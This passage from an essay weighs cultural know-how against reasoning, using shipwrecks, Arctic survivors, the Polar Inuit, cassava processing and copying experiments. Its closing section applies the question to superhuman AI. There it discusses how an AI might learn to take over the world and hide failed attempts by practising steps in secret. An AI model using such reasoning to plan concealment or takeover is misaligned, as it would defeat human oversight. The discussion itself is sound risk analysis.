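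They lived there for more than eighteen months. They killed sea lions for meat and ate the root of a large-leaved local plant. They built a hut with a chimney, using mortar that Raynal made with lime from burnt seashells. He made soap from ashes, lime and seal oil, and the men tanned sealskins with bark to make shoes. When no ship came, Raynal built a forge with sealskin bellows and made nails and tools from scrap iron. He meant to build a new vessel, but gave up because he could not make an auger good enough to drill the timbers. They enlarged the ship's dinghy instead. In July 1865 three of them sailed it to Stewart Island, off the southern tip of New Zealand, in five days. Musgrave then went back for the other two.

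On 10 May 1864, while the *Grafton*'s men were in their hut, the *Invercauld* struck the cliffs on the north-west coast of the same island. Neither crew knew the other was there. Six of the *Invercauld*'s 25 men drowned. The other 19 reached land with a few pounds of biscuit and pork and almost no equipment. They had trouble getting off the narrow shore, lost people to cold and hunger within weeks, and split into smaller groups. Only three were alive when a passing ship found them a year later.

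The *Grafton* case shows that clever outsiders can sometimes learn to live in a strange place by improvising, although Burke and Franklin failed to. Five men, including Musgrave and Raynal, fed and clothed themselves for a year and a half without local teachers, and then rescued themselves. They had to find out where the sea lions went, which plants they could eat and how to build on boggy ground.

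But the men already knew how to do much of this. People had developed soap, lime mortar, tanning and the forge over thousands of years, and Raynal had picked up enough of these techniques to adapt the recipes to seashells and seals. He knew exactly what an auger had to do, but he could not make one because he lacked a smith's skill.

Both hypotheses are consistent with this. Boyd and colleagues could point out that the men relied on European cumulative culture that Raynal remembered. Pinker could answer that the men used improvisational intelligence to choose the right recipe, find substitutes for its ingredients and adapt it to a new purpose. The case is evidence against a narrower claim, that know-how has to come from the place where people use it. Nobody had taught these men how to live on the Auckland Islands, and they survived with general crafts from the other side of the world.

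The *Grafton*'s men started in much better conditions than the *Invercauld*'s. The *Grafton* was wrecked in midsummer, and her men had months to build a hut before the weather turned. The *Invercauld*'s men, nearly four times as many, came ashore soaked at the beginning of winter, on a worse stretch of coast and with no wreck to take apart. Retellings usually explain the contrast between the crews by their behaviour. The *Grafton*'s men shared the work, agreed on rules and taught one another in the evenings, while the *Invercauld*'s left injured men behind. This may have mattered a good deal, but nothing suggests that the *Invercauld*'s men were less intelligent. In the other cases here too, luck with season, landing place and salvage can matter more than anything the survivors know.

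The *Grafton*'s men were also on the islands for only eighteen months. Sea lions grew scarce in winter, the men were hungry for long periods, and they risked the open sea in a patched dinghy because they doubted they could last. Other people had tried to settle the islands and left. A group of Māori and Moriori from the Chatham Islands stayed for about fourteen years from 1842, and a British colony that arrived in 1849 lasted less than three. The *Grafton*'s men improvised a way to survive a long visit, which is what most explorers needed, but the Netsilik lived in the Arctic all their lives.

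### Ada Blackjack on Wrangel Island

Ada Blackjack was an Iñupiaq woman from Alaska, but her upbringing had not taught her the skills that saved her. She grew up largely in the town of Nome, where missionaries taught her to read, cook and sew. She did not know how to hunt or trap when she agreed, at 23, to join an expedition as its seamstress.

The explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson organised the venture to support a claim to Wrangel Island, off the coast of Siberia. In September 1921 Blackjack landed there with four young men and supplies for about six months. Stefansson believed that competent people could live off the land almost anywhere in the Arctic. The expedition had planned to hire Inuit hunters as well, but none came. Two of the men had Arctic experience, and one had survived an earlier shipwreck on the island.

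The party hunted with some success in the first year. Ice stopped the relief ship in the summer of 1922, and by winter food was short. In January 1923 three of the men set out across the sea ice for Siberia and were never seen again. The fourth man, Lorne Knight, was already ill with scurvy. Blackjack nursed him, took over finding food, and taught herself to trap foxes and then to shoot. Knight died in June. Blackjack lived alone for about two months, shooting birds and seals and building a small boat of driftwood and skins, until a ship arrived in August.

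She is one of the best examples of someone quickly learning to live in the Arctic without a teacher. In about six months she went from barely being able to hunt to feeding herself, in conditions as bad as those faced by many explorers who died. She also outlived four men who had arrived with more experience of this kind of life, although three of them died on the ice, not from lack of food at the camp.

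Blackjack had to work out only some of what she needed to know. She could sew warm clothes, she had watched the men set traps, and she had their guns, ammunition and steel traps. The design of a steel trap supplies much of the know-how needed to catch a fox. The user still has to learn where to put it and how to hide it, but can check the result the next morning. Hunting seals through breathing holes with a harpoon takes far more skill. She was also alone mainly in summer, when birds were nesting and the worst of the cold was over.

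The island had no resident population at the time, so she can't be compared with a local community. In both her case and the *Grafton*'s, a few good tools, a basic trade and quick feedback let people learn a surprising amount. Strain's men, by contrast, had lost their tools, were constantly on the move, and often discovered that a food was poisonous only by eating it.

### What the Polar Inuit lost

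Boyd and colleagues offer a second kind of natural experiment, in which isolated communities lose useful techniques. The people in these communities had lived in one place all their lives, so the objection that explorers were sick, hurried or new to the country does not apply to them. Boyd and colleagues mention Tasmania, where the range of tools shrank after the sea cut the island off from Australia, and Pacific islands whose people gave up canoes, pottery or the bow. They regard the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland as the best-documented case.

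The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes spent winters with the Polar Inuit in the 1850s and early 1860s. They reported that these people had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without these tools, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, could take seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the Arctic char that were plentiful in nearby streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnel that other Inuit built.

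According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older Polar Inuit who knew how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (pronged fishing spears). Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they lost the finished tools too. The younger people remembered the tools but could not make them. In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit took them up at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

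The later history of their kayaks supports the idea that the Polar Inuit copied the newcomers' design rather than remembering their own. Around 1900 their kayaks were large and wide, like those of Baffin Island, rather than small and slim like those of West Greenland. If they had revived their own old design, there would be no particular reason for it to look like the newcomers'. Over the next fifty years the shape changed back towards the West Greenland type.

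This is better evidence than any of the explorer cases. The people had about forty years, knew the animals and the ice, and had strong reasons to want more food. They even knew that the missing tools could be made, which removes the most discouraging doubt an inventor faces. If understanding had been passed down with the tools, as the cognitive niche account suggests it often should be, we might expect somebody to have rebuilt at least a crude bow. Perhaps the epidemic came before the young had heard the explanations, but that would still show how much depended on a few teachers.

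The epidemic may not explain all of the loss, however. John Ross, a British naval officer, found the Polar Inuit without boats when he met them in 1818. If he was right, they lost the kayak before the epidemic of the 1820s, perhaps gradually or in some earlier misfortune. They would then have gone without kayaks for more than forty years, which makes their failure to reinvent them more striking.

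Lack of materials is another possible cause, since a kayak needs a light frame and driftwood was scarce in north-west Greenland. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Kane left a large supply of timber there when he abandoned his ship in 1855, yet Hayes found no kayaks a few years later. Lack of materials also doesn't explain the loss of entrance tunnels on snow houses, since a tunnel requires only more snow.

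The climate may have mattered too. In years when the sea stayed frozen for most of the summer, a kayak would have been little use, and people may have had no reason to keep building them. Boyd and colleagues reply, in effect, that the tools must have been useful because people adopted them immediately. That is good evidence that the tools were useful in 1862, but weaker evidence that they were useful in a colder decade before it. The growth in population is also hard to credit to the tools alone, since the migrants themselves added to it, and contact with whalers and explorers brought wood, iron and eventually guns.

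Finally, the Polar Inuit probably numbered fewer than 200. A hunter with a family to feed takes a risk when he spends a summer building a boat that may not float, and a group that small has few people with the time or inclination to try. Their failure to build kayaks could therefore reflect a shortage of inventors as much as the difficulty of the invention. No record shows whether they tried for years or hardly tried at all.

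They survived in one of the coldest inhabited places on Earth with dogs, sledges, harpoons and their remaining skills, catching seals and walrus and netting seabirds. Losing the kayak and the bow made them poorer and hungrier, but they kept most of their know-how, whereas Franklin's men had almost none of it to begin with.

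## Experiments and models of what people can work out alone

Nobody recorded how often the Polar Inuit tried to build a kayak, or whether Franklin's men ever waited at a seal's breathing hole. In a laboratory, researchers can count every attempt, give everyone the same materials and decide who may copy whom. They can also ask people afterwards what they understood. But laboratory tasks are short, and failing at them doesn't leave anyone hungry or ill.

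### Lone players, groups and random guessers

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people play a computer game in which they tried to build a valuable totem pole. Each player began with six basic materials and could combine up to four items at a time. Most combinations produced nothing, but two refined stones made a stone tool, two bunches of fibre made string, and a stone tool, string and a branch made an axe, which cut the logs for the totem. The first move alone had 209 possible combinations, and every new item added more.

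Sixty people played alone. Another sixty played in groups of six, where each player could look up the others' inventions and how to make them. Only 18% of the lone players built a totem, compared with 87% of those in groups. The researchers also ran computer programs that combined items at random, some alone and some in groups whose members could copy one another. The average scores were as follows.

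| Players | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| People | 181 | 1,461 |
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |

Copying raised people's scores eightfold but only doubled the programs' scores. Reasoning made people three and a half times as successful as the programs when both worked alone, and about fifteen times as successful in groups. People working alone outscored programs that could copy from five others. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence matters little, because copying helped players much more when they could also think about what to try next. On their first move, the sixty lone players tried only 20 of the 209 combinations between them. All 20 failed, but the players clearly had similar ideas about what might work.

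The best lone player scored 1,250, and 70% of players in groups scored at least that much. This is good evidence that groups can produce things that none of their members could produce alone in the same time. However, six people make roughly six times as many attempts as one, and no lone player had six times as long, so the game does not rule out that an individual could have caught up with more time.

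In another version, group members could see what the others had made but not how. Their average score fell to 654, and none of them beat the best lone player. Similarly, a stranger who eats a nardoo cake or handles a finished harpoon doesn't see how it was made. Derex and Boyd expect reasoning to help less with a harder task such as building a kayak, because their players already had a rough idea of what stones, string and axes are for.

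Group size also affected scores, with groups of three averaging 774, about half the score of groups of six. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report mixed evidence from real societies. Among ten island societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Two earlier analyses, mostly of northern peoples in the Americas, did not find this relationship, but they did not measure contact between neighbouring groups, which can make up for small numbers. The Polar Inuit were few and had no such contact for decades.

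### Three experiments with a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment from Lille that tested what participants understood, which the totem game had not done. They asked 140 students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings.

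The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The wheel's speed is determined by how close the weights are to the hub, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and by whether they start the wheel off balance, which can give it a push at the beginning. After their five tries, students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

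In the chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the first students finished with wheels that averaged about 124 metres an hour. The fifth students reached 146, close to the maximum of about 154. But the fifth students understood the wheels no better than the first, scoring 4.5 out of ten on the test of understanding compared with 4.6.

In half the chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not make their wheels improve any faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 18 received an irrelevant one and only six received one that covered both causes of speed. Those who received a theory about one cause understood that cause better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other cause. Passing on an explanation can therefore make people search less widely, a drawback that proponents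 of the cognitive niche hypothesis tend to overlook.

Even so, the students favoured sensible settings over random ones, and the researchers accept that this sped up the improvement. Nobody in the Lille experiment made all 25 tries alone, so it cannot show that a chain of five does better than one person making the same number of tries.

Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted the test because, for each pair of wheels, students could answer "no difference", which was never correct. One of the group recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they suspected students, assuming all three answers were equally common, of choosing it about a third of the time. This would lower everyone's score, including the first student's, so it could hide a small improvement but not, by itself, a large one.

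The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option. This time understanding rose along with speed. People who had never worked with the wheel did worse on the tests than people who had. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a further experiment, in which people had to improve a physical system using incomplete information. Performance and understanding again rose together.

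Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel task a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They split the participants among three conditions, each with six chains of five people. The first condition repeated the Lille design with written theories. In the second, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked. In the third, people passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. Wheel speed rose in all three conditions.

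Scores on the original Lille test rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. But the written theories got better from the first person to the fourth, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The fifth person's theories were worse, perhaps because that person knew nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the Lille test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare pictures of wheels.

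In all three cities, many people began with a slower wheel than the one they inherited, apparently because they wanted to try their own ideas first. Blind copiers would have started with the inherited wheel. A later brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, likewise found that the brain areas people use for technical reasoning are active while they watch someone else make a tool. This activity does not show that the watchers understood the tool correctly, though, and most of the Lille theories were wrong or incomplete.

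The Lille result still shows that a design can improve a good deal without its makers understanding any better why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, argues that people need only copy successful solutions selectively. The Lyon and Gothenburg results suggest that understanding often grows anyway. None of this shows which process produced the Netsilik harpoon. Högberg and colleagues point out that the participants were literate students who set the weights through a computer and never touched the wheel. Some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. Participants also learned the result of each try within moments, which no one learning to prepare a slow poison can do.

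### What untaught people can make, and what makers understand

People can work out some useful things for themselves. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people with no instruction planned and built baskets on their first attempt, and those who worked alone improved their designs over later attempts. In 2022 William Snyder and colleagues reported that volunteers who had never learned to work stone, when they needed something to cut with, discovered the basic ways of striking sharp flakes by themselves. The earliest stone tools may therefore have required no teaching. These tasks resemble the tent door on Amundsen's ship, because anyone can see at once whether a basket holds its load or a flake cuts.

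The basket study also notes that a finished object can reveal how somebody made it, but is less likely to do so the more causally opaque it is. Opacity depends on the user as well as the object, because a chemist can see a reason to soak a poisonous root where a sailor cannot.

Boyd and colleagues give several reasons to think that people often learn opaque practices without explanation. In many societies, adults discourage children's questions and seldom explain why they do things. In experiments with puzzle boxes, an adult opens the box using some actions that help and some that obviously do not. Children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and open the box more efficiently. Copying everything is inefficient with a simple box, but it helps children who will later have to prepare food in ways that nobody can explain.

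The burning chemical in chilli peppers evolved to keep mammals away. Infants dislike it, and attempts to train rats to enjoy it have failed. People in the Americas nevertheless learned to put chillies in meat dishes, which probably protected them from germs they didn't know existed. This is fairly good evidence that people can benefit from a practice without understanding it, though they may have started using chillies for the flavour and gained the protection by luck.

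Bows are a better test of ordinary technology because hunters can see what a bow does. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported on bowmakers among the Hadza of Tanzania, whose long bows Henrich had compared with those of the San. The bowmakers understood some but not all of the mechanics of their bows. This fits neither blind copying nor the passing down of a complete explanation.

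In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd and colleagues admit that they do not know how far people understand the technologies they depend on. They describe a middle position between full understanding and blind copying, in which a limited understanding makes useful changes more common and people then copy the results without much idea of why they work. The experiments fit this position best.

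### Why saving effort is not enough

Boyd and colleagues cite evolutionary models of copying to dispute Barrett and colleagues' view that culture is beneficial because it spreads the effort of each discovery across many people. Alan Rogers published the simplest of these models in 1988.

Suppose knowing the right way to fish a river is worth 10 units of food a year. Working it out uses up 2 units, so a person who does so each year gains 8. Copying a random person's method from the year before uses up none. The river changes course one year in ten on average, and then every old method stops working.

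When almost everybody works things out, a rare copier has the right method nine years in ten. He gains 9 units on average, more than his hard-working neighbours, so natural selection favours a tendency to copy. But as copying spreads, more people copy somebody who copied somebody else, and the chain leads back to a discovery made before the river last changed. If *p* is the share of people who copy and *u* is the yearly chance of a change, a copier's long-run chance of having the right method is

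*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 − (1 − *u*)*p*]

Copying stops spreading when *q* falls to 0.8, because copiers then gain the same 8 units as everyone else. With *u* at 0.1, this happens when five people in nine copy. People then average 8 units each, the same as if nobody had copied.

The long-run average is still 8 even if the river changes only once in a thousand years. Copying then spreads until 99.6% of people do it, which leaves so few to discover anything that, after a change, about 170 years pass before half the copiers have a method that works.

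Boyd and colleagues describe three ways in which copying can make a whole population better off. First, people can work things out for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. A hunter who happens to see ice of a certain colour break up in the wind learns something with little effort, and others who didn't see it can copy him. Second, people can improve what they copy and pass on the improvement. Third, they can compare several people and copy the most successful.

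The model refutes the claim that sharing the burden of discovery is enough, but it counts less against the cognitive niche hypothesis as a whole. Barrett and colleagues also say that knowledge accumulates, which is one of the three ways to avoid the model's result. The model also assumes that discoverers get nothing from those who copy them. In practice, as Boyd and colleagues point out elsewhere, people often reward a skilled person for the chance to learn from him, as Amundsen paid Teraiu. They add that in some models a population also does better when people live among relatives, because a discoverer then mostly helps his own kin, though they had said in 2011 that realistic degrees of kinship made no real difference.

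### Improving a bow and inventing one

Boyd and colleagues explain accumulation with an idea that the biologist R. A. Fisher developed for genetic evolution. How well a bow shoots depends on many features, including its length, width, cross-section, taper and recurve (the backward bend of an unstrung bow). Each possible bow is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and one of those points is the best design. A bowyer who makes a very small change in a random direction has nearly an even chance of moving closer to it. A large change will improve the bow only if it goes in roughly the right direction, and even then it may overshoot.

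The table gives the chance that a random change improves a bow whose design is 10 units from the best one. The figures hold if all features matter equally and performance depends only on the distance from the best design.

| Size of the change | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| 10 units | 25% | 15.6% |
| 19 units | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 20 units or more | 0% | 0% |

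Large changes become less likely to help as the number of features grows, and a real bow has many more than five. Small changes gain so little that one person may not live long enough to get far, but copying lets each generation build on the last. If a bowyer starts ten units from the best bow and can close one unit in a lifetime, then without copying every generation ends up nine units away, whereas the tenth generation reaches the best bow if each apprentice starts from his teacher's last one.

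In these terms, a Netsilik bow maker starts much closer to a good design for local materials than an equally intelligent stranded sailor does.

Tools with a surviving history often improved slowly. According to Boyd and colleagues, the axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century had a light, rounded back, which made them hard to swing accurately and useless as hammers. Blacksmiths there took about a century to develop the heavy, flat-backed axe that people use today.

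Ships' rudders fit this account less well. Mediterranean ships had long rudders on the sides of the hull, and these grew as the ships did. One on a thirteenth-century trading ship was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. The hinged stern rudder came from the Baltic, where shipbuilders had probably combined a Norse side rudder with the iron hinges used on castle and cathedral doors. It produced less turning force, so ships that used it were hard to handle until builders changed the masts and hull shape over several centuries. Small changes to a side rudder would never have turned it into a hinged stern rudder. Somebody had to apply the idea of a door hinge to a ship, and may well have had a good reason to think it would work.

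Reasoning can also make large changes much safer than the table suggests, because a person who understands something about bows does not choose the direction of a change at random. The back of a bow stretches when the archer draws it, and sinew resists stretching better than wood does. Someone who knew both facts might add a sinew backing in one step with a good chance of success. The model shows why people who don't understand bows should make small changes, but it does not establish how much bowyers understood.

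Clarke and Heyes ask why good designs would spread if people cannot recognise them. Anyone can judge a bow by seeing how far the arrow goes. They suggest that when results are harder to judge, a habit of copying older or prestigious people could be enough, provided that such people use better designs more often than others do. That condition is least likely to hold for a practice whose benefit appears long afterwards, because people doing it wrong look as healthy as everyone else for weeks or years.

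### Five steps and a four-week delay

Suppose people prepare a poisonous root in five steps: peeling, grating, soaking, squeezing and baking. Some of the steps may be unnecessary. Anyone who eats badly prepared root feels well for four weeks and then falls ill. Doing or skipping each step gives 2⁵ = 32 possible recipes. Testing each one for four weeks would take a person 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, even with no time off to recover.

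Someone who already has the full recipe can do much better by leaving out one step at a time. If he falls ill, he puts the step back, and if he stays well, he leaves it out for good. After five trials, or 20 weeks, he has a recipe with no step that he could safely remove, as long as no step makes the food worse. Someone who copies the full recipe faithfully needs no trials and is safe from the first meal, although he may go on doing unnecessary steps all his life.

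| Method | Rounds of testing | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every recipe in turn | 32 | 128 |
| Start from the full recipe and drop one step at a time | 5 | 20 |
| Do the same after correctly reasoning that two steps are useless | 3 | 12 |
| Have five people each drop a different step, then test the shortened recipe | 2 | 8 |
| Copy the full recipe | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning and cooperation reduce the number of rounds. A cook who realises that peeling and squeezing cannot matter has only three steps left to test. Five people who each leave out a different step get all their answers in the first month. They still need another round to check the shortened recipe, because soaking and baking might each be enough alone. In that case, dropping either step would be safe, but dropping both would be dangerous.

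Testing a recipe by eating it takes four weeks because the illness takes that long to appear, and neither reasoning nor cooperation makes it appear sooner. A cook can avoid the wait only by finding an earlier sign of harm, such as a bitter taste or a sick animal, or by knowing enough about the poison to predict the result. Wills died about six weeks after finding nardoo, which was enough time for only one complete trial.

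The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that an unsafe recipe always causes illness. Suppose an unsafe recipe makes a person ill in only one trial out of three. One healthy month is then weak evidence that the recipe is safe. To keep the chance of mistaking an unsafe recipe for a safe one below 5%, a lone cook would have to eat it for eight separate months without falling ill. Testing all five steps could take up to 160 weeks instead of 20. A village could collect the same evidence much faster, but only if people kept track of who had eaten what.

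A slow poison can make one person's sensible experiment dangerous to others. A woman who skips the soaking and still feels well after three weeks has saved herself a lot of work. Her neighbours notice that she has more free time, and several copy her before anybody falls ill. When people do fall ill, they may blame bad water or a curse. In this situation, a community that copies the whole recipe without question will be healthier than one whose cooks experiment with it.

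### The dispute over bitter cassava

The best-known real example is bitter cassava, also called manioc, a starchy root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Amazon make it safe to eat through a long series of steps. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that someone who reasoned about each step would probably do worse than someone who followed custom.

Several readers of Scott Alexander's review of the book objected that badly prepared bitter cassava can cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, so people would soon discover that it was dangerous. People could also watch what happened to animals and insects that ate it, and compare it with sweet cassava, which needs much less preparation. Farmers have bred the plant for thousands of years, which suggests that they knew which qualities they wanted. On this view, the Tukanoans' ancestors experimented, kept what worked and told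 their children. The lack of an explanation today may mean only that a long tradition preserved the steps better than the reasons for them.

The critics add that Tukanoans might be healthy partly because generations of eating cassava have made their bodies better at getting rid of cyanide. This is conjecture, but it is a reasonable caution against attributing all of their good health to the recipe.

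Richerson and Boyd (2020) give the main reply in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term. A cook who stops treating the root as soon as the bitterness has gone and nobody feels sick may still be slowly poisoning her family. People can learn from rapid illness that the root needs treatment, but not how much treatment is enough.

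The critics are probably right about the early steps. People can learn from a bad meal the night before, and soaking or heating a bitter root is an obvious thing to try. The reply to the critics is stronger for whatever steps remove the last traces of poison. People could discover by observation that these steps matter only if they connected an illness with a way of cooking their family had adopted long before, and ruled out everything else that had happened since.

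The late steps may have had other causes. Cooks may have added them to improve the flavour or make the food keep longer, and the families who did so may have stayed healthier without knowing why. Some people may have overprepared the root out of caution after seeing someone badly poisoned. Or villagers may have noticed over many years that their neighbours, who took less trouble, were often ill. Only the last explanation requires anyone to have discovered the slow poisoning, but the others also involve reasoning, whether about flavour, storage or the danger of a large dose. Without a record of how the recipe developed, nobody can say how much each contributed.

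Cassava later spread to Africa, where poisoning from it remains a public health problem. Henrich takes this as a sign that people do not easily reinvent the missing processing steps. The continued poisoning is some evidence for that, since many communities have had generations to find them. But people who know the risk also take shortcuts when they are hungry or have little time, so poisoning is not always a sign of ignorance.

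Faithful copying can also fail when people move to a new continent. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, in response to Henrich's example, that people who know why a technique works are better able to change it when their materials or surroundings change. For example, a cook who soaks a more bitter root for only the customary number of days may make her family ill, but if she knows that soaking removes a poison, she has a reason to soak it for longer.

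## Whether the argument applies to superhuman AI

The lost-explorer argument matters for superhuman AI only if even a system that reasons far better than any human would fail without inherited know-how. Such a system might be able to adapt an inherited recipe for cooking one root to any new root, or need no recipe at all.

### Levy and the Martian model

The philosopher Neil Levy made the most direct attempt to draw conclusions about AI from the explorers, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He starts from the common fear that people will build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that it will design a better one, and that the fate of humans will soon depend on machines as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Levy expects machines to become much more intelligent than people this century, but he doubts that intelligence alone would give them control.

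Levy traces the fear of superhuman AI to what he calls the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by solving one problem after another with science. On this model, humans spread across the Earth because they could reason out how to live in each new place, which is roughly Pinker's idea of the cognitive niche. Levy's counterexamples are Franklin's crews and Burke and Wills, who were clever and well prepared but could not work out how to live where they were. He concludes that humans owe their success to cumulative culture, for which intelligence is necessary but not sufficient. He therefore argues that people who assume a more intelligent machine must be more powerful are relying on a false account of human success.

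Levy's account of the cases is simpler than the historical record. He writes that Burke's party rejected local help and failed to roast nardoo before grinding it. But Burke spent days looking for the Yandruwandha, and nobody has established which step, if any, made nardoo safe. Still, Levy's argument requires only that intelligence alone was not enough, and the cases give that some support.

The larger problem is that Levy removes one reason to expect intelligent machines to dominate without giving a reason to expect that they won't. He recognises this, pointing out that humans outcompete birds without flying, so machines might outcompete humans without having what made humans successful. People may need culture mainly to make up for defects in their reasoning. For example, scientists look too hard for evidence in favour of their own theories, and their rivals correct for it. A machine without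 that bias might not need rivals to correct it. Levy replies that some defects are probably unavoidable, because almost anything can bear on a decision and no reasoner can consider everything.

He also concedes that nothing prevents AIs from acquiring culture, and that they might accumulate it faster than people do. His optimism then depends on a different argument, that groups reason better when their members think differently, so AIs would have a reason to keep humans flourishing as a source of new ideas. He allows that AIs might simulate that variety instead, and says he has not offered "anything like a decisive argument".

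In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich also worried that a population of AIs might be too uniform and might lose the copying errors that have led to many inventions. Patel suggested copying a successful company of AIs a thousand times. Henrich objected that the copies would go out of date as the world changed, but added that running many different variants could fix that. If AIs can get variety from one another, they need humans much less for it, so Levy's reassurance is weak.

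### An AI that has to fail first

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, extends the argument to any intelligence. It cites deaths on Arctic expeditions as a sign that people do badly when they stray far from what they have practised. It then asks how a superhuman AI would know how to take over the world, which nobody has done. According to the essay, the AI would need data on what works and could get them only by "trying and conspicuously failing".

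The essay supports this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size and to the amount of text it has learned from. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the amount of text. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. The essay treats *N* as the amount of thinking and *D* as the amount of observing. If *N* grows without limit while *D* stays the same, the middle term shrinks toward zero but the last term remains, so more thinking cannot make up for the missing observations.

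However, the formula describes particular ways of learning. A better learner would get more out of the same text, making *B* smaller. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that this will happen quickly, and cites two analysts who credit recent gains in efficiency mostly to better data. But people already learn much more efficiently than language models. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, calculates that the text used to train GPT-3 would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud, whereas a person has to learn everything in less than a million hours (about 114 years). Griffiths notes that evolution may have done some of the person's learning in advance, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference in efficiency.

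The failures could also be hidden. The first atomic bomb worked on its first full test in July 1945, after its builders had spent years secretly testing the parts separately. Even an unprecedented task can consist of steps that can be practised in secret. The essay replies that an AI would also need experience of hiding its failures, but an AI could imitate the many secret projects in human history.

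*Limits to Learning* predicts that the danger to people will come from groups of AIs that run part of the economy and develop their own culture. The reassurance about a single AI therefore matters less, because AIs are easy to copy and one system can quickly become a group.

### Intelligence did not vary

Explorers and locals differed in know-how but had the same innate intelligence. The cases therefore fill only the top row of this table.

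| Intelligence | Without local know-how | With local know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Most of Franklin's and Burke's parties died | The Netsilik and Yandruwandha raised families |
| Far above human | No cases | No cases |

The top row shows how much know-how matters to people. It cannot show how much a far more intelligent being would suffer without it, because the people compared hardly differ in intelligence. Levy adds that human abilities have grown enormously in the past 50,000 years, while human intelligence has probably changed much less. That comparison has the same limit, since know-how varies in it but intelligence hardly does.

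Some writers look to exceptional people for evidence about higher intelligence. In the comments on *Limits to Learning*, its author points out that the mathematician John von Neumann could not cure his own cancer. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else.

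These examples do compare people of different intelligence, and they suggest that being the cleverest person in a society brings only limited power. But von Neumann had a single human brain that worked at normal speed, and he died at 53. His career is weak evidence about a system that thinks thousands of times faster and has many copies running at once.

*Limits to Learning* also claims that humans are individually little or no more intelligent than chimpanzees. If that were true, the evidence would be even less informative, because intelligence would have stayed nearly constant across the history the essay relies on. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) uses Henrich's work to argue that general intelligence depends on a community, which bigger models cannot supply by themselves. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only available example, which makes it hard to separate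 what any intelligence needs from what humans happen to need.

The totem game is one of the few tests that varied both reasoning and copying. Copying helped people far more than it helped programs that guessed at random. If this pattern continued above the human level, a superhuman AI would gain more from inherited knowledge than people do. That isn't a safe assumption, because the step from human to superhuman reasoning may be quite unlike the step from random guessing to human reasoning.

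### How much follows from a little data

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit of information. People receive about four million bits in a month and a half, then nothing for ten years. Analysts work out that the message is probably a picture of objects in a world with different physics. By the third picture, they have a fairly good theory of how those objects move. The senders, who think far more slowly, never realise how much people on Earth have learned.

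Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that, in theory, one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even within that limit, fifteen yes-or-no answers could pick out any one of the 20,736 settings of the Lille wheel, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768.

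This requires each answer to rule out half the possibilities, and real problems seldom allow tests that do so. No single test can show whether a wheel's best setting is in the first half of a list, so the students had to try a setting and measure the speed. The result told them about other settings only if they had some idea of how the wheel worked.

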